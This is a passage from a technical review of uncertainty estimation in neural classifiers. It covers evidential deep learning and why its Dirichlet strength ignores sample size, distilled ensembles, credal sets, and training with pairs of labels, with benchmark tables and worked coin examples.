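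Dropping the first assumption still doesn't make the strength depend on the sample size. If each input appears once in the training data, with one label, a flexible network's optimum at that input is $\text{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \nu\,\mathbf{e}_y)$. With ν = 100 and the first class as the label, that is Dir(101,1,1), which has the same strength of 103. Between the training inputs, the strength depends on how the network generalises. It could happen to change with the sample size there, but the loss doesn't require it to.

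Flexibility is most doubtful for Posterior Networks, which multiply a density by the number of training examples in each class, so the strength could depend on sample size. However, the encoder can raise or lower the density by packing the training images more tightly or more loosely, and the loss favours whatever density brings the strength to K + ν.

The formula also doesn't cover inputs that never occur in training. Prior Networks add a loss term for these, which is minimised when the output is the prior $\text{Dir}(\alpha_0)$. For belief matching and Posterior Networks, the output on unfamiliar inputs depends on the architecture and on generalisation.

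Several losses don't lead to this Dirichlet:

- **Squared error.** With a flat prior, the ideal second-order density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\pi-\eta\rVert^2/\lambda)$, a bell-shaped bump around the true probabilities. Its width depends on λ and not on the sample size, but it isn't a Dirichlet, so the network has to approximate it.
- **Forward KL.** If the classes overlap, the target is a mixture that no single Dirichlet can match.
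- **Fisher weighting.** In I-EDL, the weights in the loss depend on the network's own output. Shen and colleagues show that their proof breaks down here, because a term that was constant for the other losses now depends on the network.

Shen and colleagues analyse squared error with a penalty on all the evidence, but the original EDL of Sensoy and colleagues exempts the evidence for the correct class. If an input can have only one label, nothing in the original loss limits that evidence, so the optimal strength is infinite and uncertainty vanishes. But this optimum is the same whether there is one training image or a million.

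A simpler argument covers all of these losses. With a fixed penalty weight, the expected loss at an input depends only on the Dirichlet parameters, the true class probabilities and the weight, so its minimum can't depend on the number of examples. The formula from Shen and colleagues gives that minimum exactly for an important group of methods.

### Tests of sample size and penalty weight

To check whether real networks behave this way, Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on samples of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out test images. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but the mutual information stayed almost constant. They saw the same pattern on two-dimensional artificial data. When they varied λ, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with it.

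They stress in their summary that epistemic uncertainty never reaches zero, but this is a minor problem when λ is small. With ten classes and their default λ of 0.0001, the target for an unambiguous image has a mutual information of about 0.0004 nats. The more serious problem is that a network trained on very few images has the same target, even though it should be much less certain.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four OOD datasets. Smaller values gave a higher average AUROC. For familiar images, λ = 0.1 corresponds to a target strength of 20 and λ = 0.0001 to one of 10,010. OOD detection thus worked best when the loss pushed the network toward near-certainty about every familiar image, regardless of how much the network had learned about it.

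### Dirichlet strength as an energy score

If the strength S isn't a count of evidence, its success at OOD detection needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues compare these methods to energy training, which also controls S because the energy is −ln S. A reverse-KL Prior Network pushes S towards roughly ν on familiar inputs and K on OOD inputs, which correspond to energies of −ln ν and −ln K. With K = 10 classes and ν = 10,000, these energies are −9.2 and −2.3.

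On this reading, the details of the Dirichlet loss should matter little as long as the strength reaches the right value. To test this, Shen and colleagues replaced the reverse KL with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target $\alpha_0 + \nu\,\mathbf{e}_y$. This loss has no probabilistic justification, but the networks detected OOD images and ambiguous images about as well as before. The two losses agree closely only when labels are nearly unambiguous. For the example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and ν = 100, the replacement's optimum is about Dir(25.3, 2.5, 1.6), which gives the first class a probability of 0.86. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for data with substantial label noise.

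The comparison with energy training fits Prior Networks best. Belief matching trains only on familiar inputs, so its loss raises S there but doesn't lower it elsewhere. Whether S stays low on unfamiliar inputs depends on the network, which may be why belief matching failed on two-dimensional artificial data but did well on photographs. Jürgens and colleagues suggest a related explanation. They think evidential scores may act as density estimates in feature space, but say this needs more research.

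### Is a useful ranking enough?

One reply is that an uncertainty score needs no Bayesian meaning to detect OOD inputs, as long as it is higher for them than for familiar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest that it probably explains why evidential methods do well at OOD detection.

This reply is compatible with the theorem because it gives up the claim that the theorem refutes. It works for a filter that sends the strangest inputs to a human, if someone has tested the filter on realistic examples and chosen its threshold from data. It doesn't help with decisions that depend on how much the model has learned. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 500 scans and later on 50,000. The target strength is the same both times, so the hospital can't use a low vacuity to judge whether the first model needed more data. The loss also doesn't push the strength lower for a rare disease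 than for a common one. A network may still learn such a difference by accident, but one would have to test for it.

### Disputes about the two kinds of uncertainty

Another reply is that evidential methods' failure to reproduce the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty might not be a serious fault if the split is unsound. Bickford Smith and colleagues dispute the split in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Jürgens and colleagues also mention 2023 work in which Wimmer and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to divide total uncertainty into two parts that add up.

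This weakens one of Shen and colleagues' objections, that the expected entropy depends on λ whereas true aleatoric uncertainty is a fixed property of the data. Exact Bayesian inference has a similar flaw. Someone who starts from a flat prior and sees ten labels, seven of the first class, two of the second and one of the third, correctly arrives at Dir(8,3,2), whose expected entropy is 0.854 nats rather than the true 0.802. But the Bayesian's estimate approaches 0.802 as more labels arrive, while the network's target stays fixed.

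The main result doesn't depend on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The formula fixes the whole Dirichlet, so its strength, variance, differential entropy and any other score calculated from it are independent of the sample size. Even if we dropped the two terms, it would still matter in practice whether the output becomes more certain as evidence accumulates.

### The Bayesian reformulation of 2026

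The most direct reply came in May 2026. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive evidential learning from a generalised form of Bayesian inference. (The first author is Yuanye Liu, who is not the first author of either the energy score or SNGP.) Ordinary Bayesian updating adds 1 to the parameter of the observed class. The generalised version raises the likelihood to a power τ, so a single label adds τ:

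$$q_\tau(\pi \mid y) \propto \pi_y^{\tau}\;\text{Dir}(\pi;\alpha_0) = \text{Dir}(\pi;\,\alpha_0 + \tau\,\mathbf{e}_y)$$

Training a network to approximate this distribution gives the belief matching loss with λ = 1/τ, so their τ is the same as Shen and colleagues' ν. The derivation gives the loss a Bayesian interpretation, in which every label counts as τ labels, but doesn't change its optimum.

Liu and colleagues agree with the critics that epistemic uncertainty doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data. They argue that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty, which Malinin and Gales attributed to a mismatch between an input and the training distribution. That kind of uncertainty need not vanish as the training set grows.

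Their evidence is that vacuity behaves like mutual information, which Malinin and Gales used to measure distributional uncertainty. As the Dirichlet strength S grows, mutual information approaches (K − 1)/(2S), so both scores shrink in proportion to 1/S. In their experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, vacuity, mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet rose together as corruption worsened, while an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty showed a different pattern.

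But all three scores come from the same Dirichlet and depend mainly on S, so they would almost certainly agree whether or not S measures how far an input is from the training distribution. The loss can't ensure that S measures this, because it includes no unfamiliar inputs. The claim that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty therefore depends on OOD tests, as it did before the reformulation.

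Their method also changes training by varying the prior's strength with the evidence and lowering τ as the network's accumulated strength rises, which makes the penalty heavier. This schedule doesn't give larger datasets a sharper target. In OOD detection with vacuity, the method's AUPR for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 0.926, compared with 0.850 for R-EDL, but its standard deviation between runs was 0.060. For telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, its AUPR was 0.854, below R-EDL's 0.877.

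## Learning the spread from several models: distilled ensembles and credal sets

If single labels can't tell a network how certain to be, as Shen and colleagues' formula implies for the usual losses, the information has to come from somewhere else. One source is disagreement among models trained on the same data, whose predictions for an input form a sample from a second-order distribution. For example, suppose three softmax networks classify the same photograph:

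| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average prediction has an entropy of 1.030 nats, while the three networks' individual predictions have a mean entropy of 0.945 nats. The difference, 0.085 nats, is the mutual information, which is the usual measure of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. The methods below also start from the predictions of several networks, and either compress them into a single network or turn them into a set of distributions.

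### Fitting one Dirichlet network to an ensemble

Distillation means training one network to imitate others. The ordinary kind trains the new network, or student, on the ensemble's average. That loses the disagreement, because three networks that all gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce the same student. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, preserve it by giving the student a Dirichlet output:

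1. Train M softmax networks from different random starts.
2. Run all of them on the training inputs and store their probabilities, $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$, for each input.
3. Train a single network, with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, to give these stored vectors a high density:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \text{Dir}\bigl(\pi^{(m)};\alpha\bigr) = \sum_{k}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \ln\Gamma(S) - \sum_{k}(\alpha_k-1)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln \pi_k^{(m)}$$

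This is maximum likelihood estimation, with probability vectors as the data. The best fit for the photograph is about Dir(6.1, 3.9, 2.4), with a strength of 12.4 and a mutual information of 0.076, close to the ensemble's 0.085. If the networks had agreed more closely, the best-fit strength would have been higher. Here the loss does determine S, because its targets are first-order distributions rather than labels.

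Training is difficult at first because the ensemble's predictions on training images usually lie near a corner of the triangle of class probabilities, while an untrained Dirichlet has most of its density near the centre. Malinin and colleagues therefore bring the two distributions closer together by dividing the logits of both the ensemble and the student by a temperature, which they lower to 1 during training. They found this essential on images.

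They tested the method with ensembles of 100 networks. The table gives their results, including those for a version that also trained the student on the ensemble's predictions for extra images (CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 student, and the reverse). The AUROC is for detecting LSUN scenes, which none of the networks had trained on. It uses mutual information where the method provides it and entropy otherwise.

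| | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 error (%) | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 error (%) | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |

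The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction was more accurate than a single ordinary network but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar scenes. The Dirichlet student recovered much of the ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-100, and adding the extra images recovered most of the rest.

The student copies whatever the ensemble predicts for those images, so they don't need labels and nobody has to declare them OOD. Training a Prior Network requires someone to decide which images are OOD, and giving all of those images a flat target can damage the network's confidence on other images. When Malinin and colleagues trained Prior Networks on the same images, the calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 37.9%.

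### Where the student departs from the ensemble

An artificial dataset with three classes arranged as spiral arms, and noise that increases outwards, shows why the extra inputs help. The Dirichlet student was nearly as accurate as the ensemble and separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly near the data. Farther away, its epistemic uncertainty was low in some regions where the ensemble's members disagreed. It had been trained on the ensemble's predictions only at the original training points, so it had not learned how those predictions behave elsewhere. Adding a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's predictions as targets, fixed this.

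Malinin and colleagues point out that ensemble members typically agree more on their training examples than on new examples of the same kind. A student that learns only from the training set is therefore trained on less disagreement than it should reproduce on new inputs, even those close to the training data.

The Dirichlet's shape is another limitation. Its variance for class k is $m_k(1-m_k)/(S+1)$, where $m_k$ is the mean and $S$ is the strength, so one strength has to describe the spread for every class. In the photograph example, matching the variance would require a strength of 8.4 for cat, 30.5 for dog and 7.0 for fox, so no Dirichlet matches all three.

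On unfamiliar images, the student's uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's predictions for these images form several clusters or a crescent. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises low density at any member's prediction, so the fitted Dirichlet spreads out to cover them all. The extra uncertainty didn't harm OOD detection, since the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images stayed about the same or improved, but it kept the student from matching the ensemble's calibration. They suggest trying a mixture of Dirichlets or a logistic-normal distribution instead.

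*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers with many classes, and *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends it to numerical predictions. The benefit of keeping the disagreement is especially clear in regression. Suppose one network predicts 10 and another 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. A student that fits a single normal distribution to both will predict 15 with a standard deviation of 5.1, as if the measurements were very noisy. A second-order student can represent the low noise and the strong disagreement separately.

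### Dropout and random subsets as sources of disagreement

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so self-distribution distillation (S2D), which Fathullah and Gales introduced in 2022, uses dropout to vary the predictions instead. In Shen and colleagues' version, one network trained with dropout makes 100 predictions for each input. A Dirichlet student then learns from those predictions as it would from an ensemble's.

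Shen and colleagues' own method, bootstrap distillation, uses more computation to get variation from the data. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training set, train a softmax network on each, and distil these networks into one. The subsets stand in for the fresh training sets that Jürgens and colleagues' reference distribution requires.

For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the reference distribution over fresh samples of 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.046. Repeatedly drawing 80 tosses at random from a single sample with 70 heads gives a standard deviation of only 0.023. Subsets of this size therefore understate the spread by half, although their spread still shrinks at the right rate as the number of tosses grows. The networks also differ for other reasons, such as their random starting weights, so the factor of two may not apply to them.

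The mutual information of Shen and colleagues' bootstrap student fell steadily as the number of training images grew, unlike that of the networks trained directly on labels. This is the best evidence for the approach, because it directly tests the defining property of epistemic uncertainty, which is that it shrinks with more data.

Shen and colleagues also compared the three distilled methods with six evidential methods trained directly on labels. The table's OOD columns give the AUROC using differential entropy, averaged over house numbers, clothing, Tiny ImageNet and corrupted images. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting misclassified CIFAR-100 images using the highest predicted probability.

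| Method | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-100, OOD | CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.798 | 0.700 | 57.9 | 0.818 |
| Belief matching | 0.941 | 0.679 | 54.3 | 0.826 |
| Posterior Network | 0.927 | 0.704 | 58.0 | 0.826 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.630 | 0.546 | 56.0 | 0.822 |
| EDL | 0.931 | 0.665 | 62.9 | 0.849 |
| I-EDL | 0.914 | 0.675 | 55.9 | 0.861 |
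| Distilled ensemble | 0.936 | 0.809 | 65.0 | 0.853 |
| S2D | 0.911 | 0.505 | 61.0 | 0.844 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.945 | 0.812 | 65.4 | 0.857 |

On CIFAR-10, using 100 extra networks improved results very little. Belief matching, which uses a single network, was only 0.004 behind bootstrap distillation. On CIFAR-100, the two methods that distil separately trained networks did far better than the others. Their lead was smaller with mutual information as the score, where the distilled ensemble reached 0.757, the bootstrap 0.732, and the best directly trained method 0.706. With this score, the bootstrap student also had an AUROC of only 0.534 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

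Distillation doesn't guarantee good results. S2D was no better than guessing on CIFAR-100 with differential entropy. Variation in the data seems to matter less for OOD detection than one might expect, since the distilled ensemble, whose members differ only in the randomness of training, nearly matched the bootstrap.

I-EDL scored slightly higher than bootstrap distillation at finding errors on both datasets, although it was almost ten points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The two methods make different mistakes, so the scores in this column don't depend only on the quality of their uncertainty scores.

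Both leading methods required training 100 networks plus the student, while a directly trained method requires one. Shen and colleagues tried the bootstrap with 5 to 100 networks and found that more networks improved OOD detection, particularly on CIFAR-100. The extra computation is all in training, since the finished student needs only one pass per prediction. Their table doesn't include the undistilled ensembles, so readers can't tell from it how much performance the students lost in distillation, or how they compare with an undistilled ensemble of five networks.

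### Calculating the Dirichlet without a student

In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (April 2026) proposed skipping the student model. They run the whole ensemble on each new input and use the method of moments to choose the Dirichlet whose means and variances match those of the members' predictions. This needs no evidential loss. An optional second step refines the fit by maximum likelihood.

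They were motivated partly by the instability of a single network's softmax scores. They trained 100 classifiers that differed only in their random starts. The probability these classifiers gave the correct class varied widely for one image of a car, and much less for one of a deer. They also report that evidential training can collapse with many classes and few examples. In one case, the network added evidence for all classes equally, and its accuracy fell to chance while the total evidence kept growing.

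In the photograph example, the three classes call for different strengths, so one has to compromise. One option is to match the sum of the variances, which is 0.0533:

$$S + 1 = \frac{\sum_k m_k(1-m_k)}{\sum_k v_k} = \frac{0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16}{0.0533} = 11.6$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of the three probabilities for class k. This gives Dir(5.3, 3.2, 2.1), with a strength of 10.6, not far from the maximum likelihood fit.

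Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki use the total variance of the Dirichlet to decide when to abstain, and report results as good as or better than those of evidential networks. But with the compromise above, the Dirichlet's total variance equals the members' total variance by construction, so it would rank inputs exactly as the raw ensemble does. In that case, any improvement over evidential networks comes from the ensemble, and the Dirichlet only summarizes it. The method also requires a forward pass through each member, whereas an evidential network needs only one pass.

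### From three predictions to a credal set

A credal set contains the first-order distributions that remain possible, without assigning probabilities to them. In most definitions, including Hofman and colleagues', the set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The idea has roots in robust Bayesian statistics, where an analyst who can't settle on one prior uses a set of them and gets a set of posteriors.

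The credal wrapper is a simple way to build one from an ensemble. For each class, it takes the smallest and largest probability that any member gives. The set then contains every distribution that respects these limits and sums to one. For the photograph:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Largest probability | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Width | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

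In the triangle of class probabilities, this set is a pentagon. Three of its corners are the networks' predictions, and the other two are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The first of these two makes dog the most likely class, although none of the networks did. Keeping only the limits for each class discards information about which probabilities occurred together, so the set is larger than it needs to be to contain the networks' predictions.

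One epistemic score is the width for the class with the highest average probability. Here that class is cat, and the width is 0.4. Another score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. The uniform distribution lies inside the pentagon, so the highest entropy is ln 3 = 1.099. The lowest is 0.802, at network 1's prediction, so the gap is 0.297. If all three networks had predicted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both scores would have been zero.

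The set also supports more cautious decisions. A rule that maximises the worst case would choose the class whose smallest probability is highest, which is cat at 0.3. A stricter rule eliminates a class only if some other class is more likely under every distribution in the set. Here it would eliminate none of the three classes, so it would return all of them or abstain.

Adding members to the ensemble affects these limits differently from mutual information. If a fourth network predicts the average, the mutual information falls from 0.085 to 0.064, but the credal set stays the same. Adding more networks that agree would never shrink the set, but a single badly trained one could make it much wider. The width therefore depends on the size of the ensemble, so one can't directly compare the widths for ensembles of five and fifty networks.

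### Keeping only the models that fit the data

One remedy for badly trained members is to admit only models that explain the training data almost as well as the best one. The relative likelihood of a model h is

$$R(h) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid h)}{\max_{h'} P(\text{data} \mid h')}$$

and the credal set contains the predictions of all models for which R(h) exceeds a threshold. For a coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses and a threshold of 0.2, any probability of heads from 0.42 to 0.90 qualifies. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range shrinks to 0.67 to 0.73. In this simple case, the set does what an epistemic measure should do, and the threshold has a clear meaning that doesn't change with the sample size.

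Nobody can list every choice of neural network weights that passes the threshold, so a practical method has to approximate the credal set with a limited number of trained networks, and it can miss distributions that belong in the set. The approach still seems competitive. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, credal relative likelihood and an ordinary ensemble both clearly outperformed a single softmax network at detecting images very unlike the training data.

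### Networks that output intervals or random sets

A single network can also produce a credal set directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes interval networks, which output a lower and an upper probability for each class, and credal deep ensembles, which combine several such networks. Its main proposal is a random-set neural network, which draws on the theory of belief functions, as EDL does, but can also assign belief to groups of classes, such as "cat or dog". EDL can assign belief only to single classes or to all classes together, which expresses complete ignorance.

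A random-set network classifying images as cat, dog or fox might assign a mass of 0.5 to cat, 0.1 to dog, 0.3 to the pair of cat and dog, and 0.1 to the set of all three. The lower probability of cat is the mass on cat alone, 0.5. The upper probability is the total mass of every set that includes cat, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. Dog ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and fox from 0 to 0.1. To get a single prediction, the network splits each set's mass equally among its classes, which gives cat 0.68, dog 0.28 and fox 0.03. EDL splits the vacuity in the same way to get its predicted probabilities.

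Ten classes can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and 100 classes can form about 10³⁰, so the random-set network uses a limited selection of groups, chosen by how the classes cluster in feature space. One set of CIFAR-10 experiments used 20 groups.

Manchingal reports better OOD detection and robustness than traditional methods. On CIFAR-10, the network was usually confident and its intervals were narrow. On images of house numbers, the interval widths varied from image to image and depended less on the confidence, so they seem to carry information that the confidence doesn't.

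It is less clear that the width measures a lack of knowledge, because these networks train on ordinary labels. For an image labelled "cat", the target belief is 1 for every group that contains cat and 0 for the others. If 70% of similar images are labelled "cat" and 30% "dog", the average target is 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 1 for the pair. The pair's belief equals the sum of the other two, which leaves no mass for the pair itself. If the loss applies a proper scoring rule to each group separately, its optimum is an ordinary first-order distribution with intervals of zero width. Any remaining width would have to come from limited data, the network's limitations or other terms in the loss, and none of these guarantees that the width shrinks at the right rate.

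Credal sets are also harder to score than single distributions, because a set that contains every distribution can never be wrong. Manchingal's evaluation adds a penalty for imprecision, with an adjustable weight, to the distance between the set and the label. A low score doesn't show that the set contains the true class probabilities, which one can check only when those probabilities are known.

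### What the output inherits from its source

A distilled Dirichlet model or credal wrapper can at best reproduce the disagreement among the ensemble members. If every member makes the same mistake, the distilled model will repeat it with high confidence, and the credal set will be narrow and far from the true probabilities.

How the copies are varied also matters, because different random starts have no effect on the result for some models. Regularised logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, has a single best solution, so five copies trained on the same ten examples will end up with identical weights. They will never disagree, although ten examples can't justify such certainty. Training each copy on a different random subset of the examples would reveal at least some of the missing uncertainty.

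Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also be unreliable in large networks. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) set out two requirements for epistemic uncertainty. It should fall as the training set grows, and it should rise as the model becomes more expressive, because a more flexible model can explain the same data in more ways. They tested ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential networks on several standard datasets. The measured uncertainty violated both requirements, and sometimes the trends were the opposite of those required.

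They argue formally that the usual measures, such as mutual information, are not the cause. The more likely cause is that the trained networks are a poor sample of the models that remain plausible given the data. This would affect every method that learns from an ensemble, because a student trained on an unrepresentative sample will learn the wrong spread.

To fix this, they add a regularisation term, the conflictual loss, to the ensemble's training. They report that the resulting epistemic uncertainty meets both requirements without making the ensemble less accurate or less well calibrated. One could in principle distil such an ensemble like any other. Shen and colleagues' bootstrap student met the first requirement in their tests, but they didn't test whether its uncertainty also rises with the size of the network.

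## Learning and testing the spread with several labels per input

Labels can reveal errors that a whole ensemble shares, but measuring the size of those errors requires several labels for at least some inputs.

### Two tosses of the same coin

Suppose one bag holds fair coins and another holds trick coins, half of them two-headed and half two-tailed. You are given one of the bags and toss each coin you draw once, without looking at its faces. Heads comes up half the time with either bag, so you can't tell which one you have, however many coins you draw, unless you toss each coin twice.

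| | Fair coins | Trick coins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of heads on both tosses | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the coins' probabilities of heads | 0 | 0.25 |

If π is the probability of heads for the coin you drew, the last row follows from the other two:

$$\text{Var}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\pi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\pi]^2 = P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2$$

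Bengs and colleagues showed that with one label per input, the expected loss depends only on the mean of π. With two labels per input, it also depends on the mean of π², and the two means together determine the variance.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The X-rays that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan would show which is true, because doctors often disagree about ambiguous scans but not about clear ones.

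### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this idea into a training method. For each input x, the network predicts two independent answers together. With ten classes, it ends in a softmax over all 100 possible pairs, and it trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The variance for class y is then

$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[\,p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

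where $p(y \mid y, x)$ is the predicted probability that the second answer is y, given that the first one was. The title compares this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. If the network already knows that a coin is fair, seeing one toss doesn't help it predict the next. For a trick coin, seeing heads raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

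The guarantee concerns groups of inputs that the network doesn't distinguish. Ordinary calibration requires the predicted probabilities to match the group's average. Second-order calibration also requires the predicted variances and covariances to match those of the true probabilities within the group. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network calibrated on pairs is automatically second-order calibrated. Its variance then limits how often the prediction p can be far from the true probability $p^*$:

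$$P\Bigl(\,|p - p^*| \geq \sqrt{V/\beta}\,\Bigr) \leq \beta$$

For example, if V is 0.0005 for a group of inputs, at least 95% of them have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction, but any particular input may be an exception.

Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, but held-out pairs of labels can be used to correct for that when the outcome is coded 0 or 1. The expected value of the product $(y_1 - p)(y_2 - p)$ is $(p^* - p)^2$, the squared gap between the true probability and the predicted one, because the noise in the two labels is independent. With a single label, the expected squared error also includes the unknown noise variance $p^*(1-p^*)$. By comparing the products with the predicted variances, one can widen the intervals until they are valid, without any assumptions about the true probabilities.

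This variance differs from the reference that Jürgens and colleagues used, which was the spread of predictions across retrained networks. Suppose a network is too simple to tell two-headed coins from two-tailed ones. With enough data, every retrained copy predicts 0.5, so the spread across copies falls to zero. The pair variance stays at 0.25 because each prediction is still wrong by 0.5. It falls to zero only when a better network learns to tell the coins apart.

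### Pair prediction in practice

The main test used CIFAR-10H, which contains several human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. According to Hofman and colleagues, 2,571 online workers supplied 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. For each image, the share of workers who chose a class serves as the true probability of that class.

Johnson and colleagues first trained their networks on CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and validation and the other half for testing. They trained the other methods on the same labels, but with each label as a separate example. In a harder version of the task, they added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's predicted variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over the classes.

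| Method | Predicted variance | Actual error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| EDL | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its variance didn't change. Pair prediction tracked the error on both tasks and, when combined with SNGP, matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy on the original task.

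The comparison somewhat favours pair prediction, because an ensemble's variance leaves out errors that its members share. EDL's gap is also partly due to a poor fit, since its accuracy was only 88.5%. The pair-prediction networks sometimes overfitted and predicted negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this.

They also applied the method to text by training a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true statements. A statement can be improbable because the model doesn't know the digit or because there are many other ways to answer. To tell these cases apart, they divide the statement's probability by its probability after the model has seen the same statement as a first answer. A ratio of 1 means that seeing the first answer didn't make the statement more probable. For digit 2,506, which the model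 hadn't learned, "That's the number six" had a ratio of 0.29 and "That's an even number" had a ratio of 0.53.

For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average ratio. This bound mostly held in the experiment. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed sentences had ratios of about 10,000. Filtering statements by how far the ratio was from 1 left no more false ones than other common filters did.

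In another experiment, a model learned routes across a frozen lake from experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model's input showed the unsafe patch only half the time. When it didn't, the model's ratios were low for routes that might cross the patch, and filtering routes by ratio left only those around the lake.

### From pairs to whole distributions

Pairs of labels are enough to estimate the variance of a second-order distribution, but not its full shape. Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if its predicted distribution matches the true one within each group of inputs that get the same output. For example, if it predicts that half of the scans in a group certainly need a cast and half certainly don't, that must be the actual mix.

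Under this condition, the expected entropy in the usual entropy split equals the average entropy of the true class probabilities in the group, and the mutual information equals their average KL divergence from the group's mean. This holds for any data distribution and any way of producing the predictions, so one can also use it to judge ensembles and Bayesian networks. However, as with ordinary calibration, a predictor can meet the condition without using its input.

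Nobody observes the true probabilities directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues work with k independent labels per input. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often each combination of k labels occurs within a group. One label gives ordinary calibration, and two give the condition that Johnson and colleagues use. With two classes, k labels determine the first k moments of the distribution, which are the averages of $\pi, \pi^2, \dots, \pi^k$.

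The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Two are enough for the Brier entropy, 4π(1 − π), because its average is twice the probability that two labels for the same input differ. This average is 1 for the fair coins and 0 for the trick coins.

Shannon entropy, the usual measure, can require more labels per input. Suppose half the coins in one bag land heads 25% of the time and the other half land heads 75% of the time. In another bag, three quarters of the coins are fair, an eighth are two-headed and an eighth are two-tailed. The average entropy is 0.562 nats for the bag of biased coins and 0.520 nats for the mixed bag. If each coin is tossed one, two or three times, the possible results have the same probabilities for both bags. With four tosses per coin, the probabilities differ, and the chance of four heads is 16.0% for the biased coins and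 17.2% for the mixed bag.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, with $K$ classes, kth-order calibration leaves an additional error of at most $K/(2\sqrt{k})$ for the full distribution. With ten classes and 50 labels per input, this bound is 0.71 out of a largest possible distance of 2. The general guarantee is therefore loose even for a dataset as heavily labelled as CIFAR-10H.

One can train a network directly on combinations of labels or correct an existing classifier. The correction groups inputs by the classifier's prediction and collects k labels for each input in a held-out set. It then outputs the label frequencies observed for a group's inputs as that group's second-order distribution. The number of inputs the proof requires grows quickly with k. For ten classes, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 8,200 per group when k is 2 and about 13 million when k is 10.

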